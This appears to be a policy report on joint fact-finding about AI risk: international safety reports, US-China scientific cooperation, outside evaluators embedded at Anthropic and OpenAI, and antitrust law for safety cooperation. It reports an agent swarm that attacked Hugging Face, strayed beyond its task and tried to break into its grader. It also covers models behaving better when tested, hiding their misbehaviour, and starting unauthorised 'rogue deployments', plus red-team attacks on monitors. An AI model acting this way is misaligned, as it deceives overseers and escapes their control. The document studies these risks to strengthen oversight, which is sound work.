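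Synthesis has advantages too. It is comparatively fast, no single company can block it by refusing to take part, and it can cover subjects that opponents would never agree to study jointly.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure could bend such reports to national interests. The main protection is that the writers control the text. It is mildly reassuring that when the United States withheld its support in 2026, the report was still published. However, governments still nominate the advisory panel, and some pressure would not be visible in the published text.

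A more basic objection is that the evidence can't support the decisions governments want to base on it. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations as an immature science, and quote UK AISI's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti proposes starting from evidence that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help, and working backwards to a practical test. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Who should bear the burden of proof is a policy question that no summary of evidence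 can settle.

Even a respected panel may not persuade the governments that appointed it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that limits AI development until a council of experts says the danger has fallen far enough. A state might reject the verdict because it cares more than the council does about mass unemployment and less about rogue AI, or because it is more or less cautious than the council in general. Finke therefore also considers asking the council narrower technical questions that the states have agreed on beforehand. Practitioners of joint fact-finding give similar advice about framing questions.

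### Chinese and American scientists in Singapore

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

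*The Singapore Consensus*, the largest joint product of scientists from the two countries, came from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Two of the eight planners came from Tsinghua. The planners circulated a draft and revised it through several rounds of comments, much as a mediator revises a single text using comments from each side.

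The result is a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring them after release. It excludes policy, and the participants contributed as individuals, so it does not commit any company or government to anything. They agreed on what scientists should find out, the first step of joint fact-finding, but nobody had promised to do the research together. Song and colleagues name some subjects on which competitors might share work out of self-interest, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety.

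Governments have also moved closer on which dangers matter. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article first published on the Forbes website, lists these as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But two governments can agree that a danger matters while their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a thousand.

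### What rivals can safely study together

Bucknall and colleagues, several of whom work at Oxford, asked which technical work rival states could share. They considered the risks that cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness.

Bucknall and colleagues judged two kinds of work to be easier to share. The first is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Inspectors can confirm such a claim without learning much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew beforehand what the others could see. A rival might still hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool, so Bucknall and colleagues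 suggest developing such tools openly and paying people to find flaws. The second kind is writing common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what both sides already know.

They rated shared infrastructure and joint evaluations as harder. A serious test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one. A study of AI attacks on power grids may reveal weaknesses in a country's grid. The facts most relevant to catastrophe are therefore among the hardest for rivals to establish together.

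Western governments have tested Chinese models without Chinese help, which is possible because many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on them were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the report as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The security results may well be sound, but the US government chose the questions and announced the conclusion, so Chinese readers had little reason to accept the report as a shared assessment.

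UK AISI has since found that two newer Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It says the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months through most of 2025. The American and British institutes resumed joint work in July 2026 with NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measured whether Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

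Open models would be a natural starting point for Chinese and American institutes, because both sides could test the same model on their own computers and neither would control the evidence. They could begin with harmless subjects, such as school maths. But when Singapore and the United States got different maths scores, they found the reason only by sharing their code and the model's answers. Rivals would be far less willing to share these for a test of hacking or biological weapons.

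## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies, autumn 2026

Government institutes test the models that developers give them, and the International AI Safety Report mostly summarises what developers publish. Neither has access to a company's training records or to engineers who could explain what went wrong last week. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders part of this access. Both companies call this embedding, but their terms differ greatly, and OpenAI's assessors get much less access than employees do.

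### The proposal of 12 September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the software that graded their work.

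Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. From late August, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

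Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which raised the question of antitrust protection. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

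The later steps depend on the first, because outsiders can't rely on a promise to slow down unless they can check whether the company keeps it. Amodei also admitted a basic limitation of Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called this a concession that a long report can be incomplete. Amodei's remark also fairly describes how a long and honest report can still disclose selectively.

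The essay compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' power. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while a non-profit evaluator's only recourse is to publish what its agreement with the company allows.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also made supportive statements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites their statements along with Amodei's and Altman's. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is not among these five executives.

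### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper gives three reasons for evaluators to work inside AI companies.

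A developer uses its models internally long before it sells them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the danger depends on the company rather than the model. An outsider with a copy of the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every place where staff use it, or how managers respond to alarms. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result.

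Embedding helps with the last problem but does not solve it. Evaluators can read records of what a model did during ordinary work, when there was no test to recognise. But a model that suspects monitoring may behave well then too, and METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour. The records would then need protection from the model.

### The White House accord

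On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies met at the White House to announce the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg said at the meeting that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed confidence in the technology.

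The signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is much weaker than Amodei's proposal, because a company could keep it by hiring a firm to review a few documents once a year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

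By the end of November, Google, Meta and xAI had done little more than sign the accord. Microsoft had Nadella's statement and its testing agreements with the American and British institutes. Apparently none of the four had published terms for embedded evaluators that an outsider could compare with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have Anthropic laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

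METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Nolan (2026) described METR's access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

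Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring an unusual perspective because AI agents have attacked it.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

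On 22 September OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026) explains the plan's two key terms in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model, with its conditions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and must include any remaining uncertainty and risk. OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions, and whether training rewarded models for deception.

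On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
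| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them used only internally, plus selected tests and many transcripts |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. It can also teach a model to cheat, if cheating earns the reward.)

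Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The non-profit's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning, which customers normally cannot see, and use some of their own tests. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in advance and any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

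Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because Apollo and Amodei locate much of the danger in internal use. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

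Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it couldn't assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know there is a gap.

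METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring system. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Such a refusal would make Goodfire's independence easier to believe, but it is still awkward for a company to assess a possible buyer impartially.

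### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and critics said that the November agreements fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee with a serious worry hesitate to contact Apollo.

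OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The assessors have access to saved versions of an unreleased model and to its raw reasoning, which is far more than outsiders normally get. That may be enough to answer the specific questions they and OpenAI have agreed on, but it is poorly suited to finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. Von Arx pointed out that employees and their messages are the best source for finding those. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger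 pledge.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September, before either company announced its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators wanted before they negotiated.

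| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR writes and publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its text, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations with different views and expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Openness about methods, terms and findings, with narrow redactions and a time limit on the redaction process | Narrow categories announced in October; METR can criticise redactions | Transluce and Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
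| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR had raised about $71 million in commitments by August | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI controls further access |
| Access like that of a highly privileged employee | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Transluce says its access is not comparable |

Anthropic's arrangement meets the condition on access much better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI does well on the forum's demand that evaluators be able to reach a company's board, since Transluce can take concerns directly to the oversight committee. The forum also wants a time limit on the redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely by arguing over deletions. It does not ask companies to release the deleted material later, but should. A secret about a training method may lose most of its value within two years, so an expiry date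 for redactions would do a developer little harm and let outsiders check old judgements.

The first condition rules out evaluators with other significant business with the company. Charities can meet it easily, but a large consulting firm such as Accenture may have many commercial ties to AI developers. If so, it would have to disclose them and keep them separate from the assessment. The condition on retaliation is the hardest to satisfy by contract, because a company can punish an evaluator just by declining to renew the arrangement.

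### What the evaluators have found

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had staff working inside the company. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions and answered further questions. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. For a February 2026 report, the reviewers read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning, but they had to think of the questions themselves and rely on the company to answer them.

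METR staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One person spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both found new weaknesses. In a wider study, METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs without permission and pursues its own aims. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the study as the first systematic one of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

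In autumn 2026 METR published three documents about Anthropic, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

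The two documents of 5 November drew on much deeper access. One was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about how to describe the amount by which AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR found in the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do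 exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

At a factor of 1.97, a year's worth of progress takes about six months and three days, compared with six months at a factor of 2. The public statement was therefore consistent with the company's estimate, but many readers would have assumed a factor further from 2. The public version omitted the figure, so only someone who read both versions could have detected this, which is a good argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

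METR's companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it estimated a speed-up of about a factor of two in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. It also shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

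METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment. Three weeks earlier, the company had described only narrow categories of information it could redact. Readers of future assessments will need to check which terms applied to each one.

### Is access the same as evidence?

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates well the objection in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Six people may have seen convincing evidence, but everyone else has to take their word for it. A critic who trusts METR learns something from its conclusion, but one who doesn't trust METR can't check that conclusion, so the two may disagree more than before.

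Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a similar concern two weeks after Amodei's essay. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants can audit a company because rules define what a profit is, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on the tests. If the evidence stays secret, other scientists cannot improve the methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

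Companies have secrets that could be stolen from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Publishing every detail of how AI speeds up research at a leading developer would also help other developers go faster, which is the opposite of what Amodei wants.

The Six Cities reanalysis shows that confidential data can support findings that opponents accept. But the reanalysts could publish every result and had to keep only individual people's records private. In METR's assessment, the material withheld from readers includes the main evidence. A second team with a different outlook could examine that evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, though the evidence would still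 not be public.

### Who controls the evaluators?

Each company chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms, and each can presumably end an arrangement it no longer likes. Mowshowitz points out in OpenAI's defence that nobody forced it to let anyone in. This is also a weakness, because a developer with something to hide can keep evaluators out. Amodei (2026) accepted this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

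Another problem with a legal requirement is that the largest companies would have a head start in writing the rules. OpenAI has already published principles for assessors, and Anthropic wants governments to make other frontier developers match its commitment. A company with thousands of employees can host several teams of evaluators without much trouble, but the same duty might be a serious burden for a small one, and some of it might be pointless for a developer that publishes its models openly. The law could avoid most of these problems by applying only to developers above a certain size or capability. Legislators could also start from conditions written by people outside the companies, such as the draft in the Evaluator Forum's letter.

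Some critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent in outlook. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. Many people in AI safety, inside and outside the companies, know one another and believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A sceptic could reasonably expect such evaluators to overestimate the dangers, or to be lenient with a company run by friends.

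METR's findings fit neither suspicion very well. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which does not suggest alarmism, and it criticised how the company had described its own estimate. Support for embedded evaluation also extends beyond one movement. Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose expectations for AI differ widely, both signed the forum's letter, as did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. But the sceptics object to who does the work, and letters of support don't resolve that objection. Practitioners of joint fact-finding would let each side nominate some of the experts. An embedded team that included someone like Narayanan would be harder for either side to dismiss.

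### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They dispute an accusation that they shared information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's September promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

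An outsider cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence from both sides. A company is entitled to stop employees from giving away its secrets, and the three dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses. But evaluators need staff to tell them about problems, and even fair dismissals may lead other employees to decide that it is safer to say nothing.

The company and the evaluators could protect both sides by publishing a list of what any employee may tell an embedded evaluator without permission, and by naming an outside person to rule on disputes. The Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation for evaluators, but not for similar protection for staff, who have more to lose.

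### Combining the evaluations

The separate evaluations do not currently provide a shared assessment of AI risk. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has studied the acceleration of research at one and is due to study misbehaviour in a single training run at the other. Readers can't tell from the two sets of findings which company is running the greater risk.

The four-company study shows that METR can put one question to several rivals and publish a common answer. The tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI also used nearly the same method, since each lasted three weeks and involved METR staff. But METR sent one person to Anthropic and two to OpenAI several months later, and the Anthropic test covered only part of the company's system. If the OpenAI team had found more weaknesses, the cause could have been the extra person, a larger target or a worse system.

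A shared assessment would start with the same questions at every company. Apollo's four safety claims at OpenAI could serve as a first draft if evaluators turned them into questions, with one more from METR's work at Anthropic:

- Has training rewarded models for working against their developers?
- Can strong tests provoke such behaviour?
- Has it happened during internal use?
- Would the company's monitors detect it?
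- How much is AI speeding up the company's research?

The evaluators would also need common methods, because the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how well it monitors. Suppose company A's monitors flag 20 serious incidents per million agent runs and company B's flag 10. The evaluators then plant fake incidents, and A's monitors catch 90% of them while B's catch 25%. If real incidents are as easy to detect as fake ones, the true rates are about 22 per million at A and 40 at B, so B has the worse problem despite flagging fewer incidents. A company that improves its monitoring will also report more incidents at first, and an assessment that counted only the reports would wrongly rate it as less safe.

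To make the counts comparable, the evaluators would have to agree on what a serious incident is, which period to cover, how hard to search and what share of a company's agents to include. They could also describe the conditions they worked under in a common format, so that readers could easily see that one team had read internal messages and another had not. Transluce plans to use one such format, AEF-1, a standard published by the Evaluator Forum. The forum says METR and SecureBio have also begun to adopt it.

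Someone would still have to combine the results. METR cannot take Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI, and each company would want assurance that its competitors would see only the finished comparison. An independent convener could collect the evaluators' answers and publish them side by side, noting differences in access and any disagreement between evaluators. The forum already asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the companies' own staff.

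Joint fact-finding would also give critics and governments a part in choosing the questions. Under the present agreements, a company and its evaluator settle the scope. That is quicker, and speed matters. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July appeared almost four months later. By then, time horizons would have roughly doubled, based on METR's estimate of the trend. Repeating a fixed set of questions every few months would avoid a new negotiation each time and show whether the answers were getting better or worse.

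Nobody has yet committed to any particular response to evaluators' findings. If evaluators found that a company's monitors missed three-quarters of serious incidents, they could publish the finding and inform the board, where the terms allow, but the company would decide what to do. Amodei's proposed law might change this, as might a commitment by the companies to pause a training run when evaluators report a specified result, although a joint commitment would raise the antitrust problem again.

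## The US dispute over antitrust protection for AI safety cooperation

In the essay that proposed slowing AI development, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public. Six days later, customers of four AI companies sued them over an alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

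Most of the public argument has been about slowing AI development. Antitrust law also matters for joint fact-finding, because rivals would have to exchange test results long before they could agree on a pause.

### How the uncertainty arose

From 2000 until December 2024, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained how they judged joint projects. The guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, including one for groups with no more than 20% of the market. When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they said the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026,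 *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

The withdrawal took away a document that company lawyers could cite when a researcher asked for permission to call a competitor. It did not change any statute or court decision, and the largest AI developers would probably have had too large a market share to use the 20% zone anyway.

Felstead reports that by June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and that several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The agencies had issued nothing on AI by early August, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

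Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane, gathers evidence that lawyers discourage cooperation. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would rarely let ordinary employees of rival developers work together. Employees of some leading developers say the same in private. In the most specific account, Frontier Model Forum director Chris Meserole told Congress that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. He said that because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

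Much of this evidence comes from people who want legal protection, and outsiders can't check it because legal advice is confidential. Schnabel and Crane admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 exchange. That is possible, but companies have many other reasons not to show competitors their unreleased models.

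### What companies can do under existing law

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The main existing routes are:

| Route | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's view of a specific plan | Often takes months; does not stop customers or states from suing |
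| FTC advisory opinion | The commission's view of a specific plan | The same |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses | Companies must notify the agencies to get the limit on damages; excludes agreements to restrict output |
| Standards body | An open procedure for writing a common test | The research act protects the body itself, but not the companies that take part |
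| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | Uncertain how much AI safety research it covers |

Felstead thinks that a well-drafted AI safety project could qualify under the research act, whose definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information. Schnabel and Crane reply that exchanges about AI are often too fast and informal for contracts and notifications. They are right about urgent cases, such as a newly discovered jailbreak that competitors need to know about within a day. But the parties to a joint study have to write down the questions, methods and publication rules anyway, so notifying the agencies would add little work.

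### One project in four steps

Suppose two leading developers want to know whether their next models could help criminals break into company networks. They start by writing a common test with 50 simulated networks, which each company runs on its own models. The antitrust risk is low because each developer remains free to build and sell what it likes, so a court would almost certainly apply the more lenient rule of reason. The risk would rise if the two used the test to exclude a smaller rival, for example by persuading large customers to reject any model that had not passed a test only rich companies could afford. Writing the test in a standards body that small developers can join would reduce that danger.

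The developers then send the unpublished scores of their unreleased models to a common evaluator. This is riskier, because a score reveals something about a company's plans. A developer whose model breaks into 24 networks may feel less need to hurry or to cut its prices if it learns that its rival's model broke into only 15. The evaluator can largely prevent this by keeping each company's score from the other until both models are on sale. A business review letter would be particularly useful at this stage. The rules for handling the data can stay the same from one model to the next, so a letter that takes months to obtain would still apply.

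Next, the developers agree that a model is dangerous if it breaks into more than 20 of the 50 networks. If this agreement only describes the evidence, it resembles an ordinary safety standard. But both companies know that people will expect a developer not to release a model that breaks into 24. If their emails show that they understood the threshold as a limit on what either could release, a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead considers having each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers any pause. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still delay the other company's product. It would be safer for a government agency to set the threshold, or for each developer to announce its own.

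Finally, the developers agree to hold back both models for three months. This is by far the riskiest step because two competitors have agreed to keep products off the market. A court might condemn the agreement under the per se rule without considering their reasons. Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* might prevent them from defending it on public safety grounds. Felstead points out that features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

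If a jury found that the delay made the service worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for three months, their total loss would be $30 million. American courts normally triple antitrust damages, which would bring the award to $90 million. The research act would limit damages to $30 million for a joint research project, but it does not apply to restrictions on output.

OpenAI's charter already contains a promise that could lead to this kind of agreement. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project presumably requires that project's consent, so Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise might amount to an illegal restriction on output.

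A joint study doesn't need the last step, and it usually doesn't need an agreed threshold either. The evaluator could report that one model broke into 24 networks and the other into 15, explain how it ran the test, and leave each developer and the government to decide what to do.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 two senators and two representatives, a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber, introduced a bill that would protect all four steps. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

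- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, copying or using AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security
- AI giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down
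- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access to AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would allow companies to share information and assistance to test for, analyse or reduce these risks. It would also allow them to agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The notice would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests.

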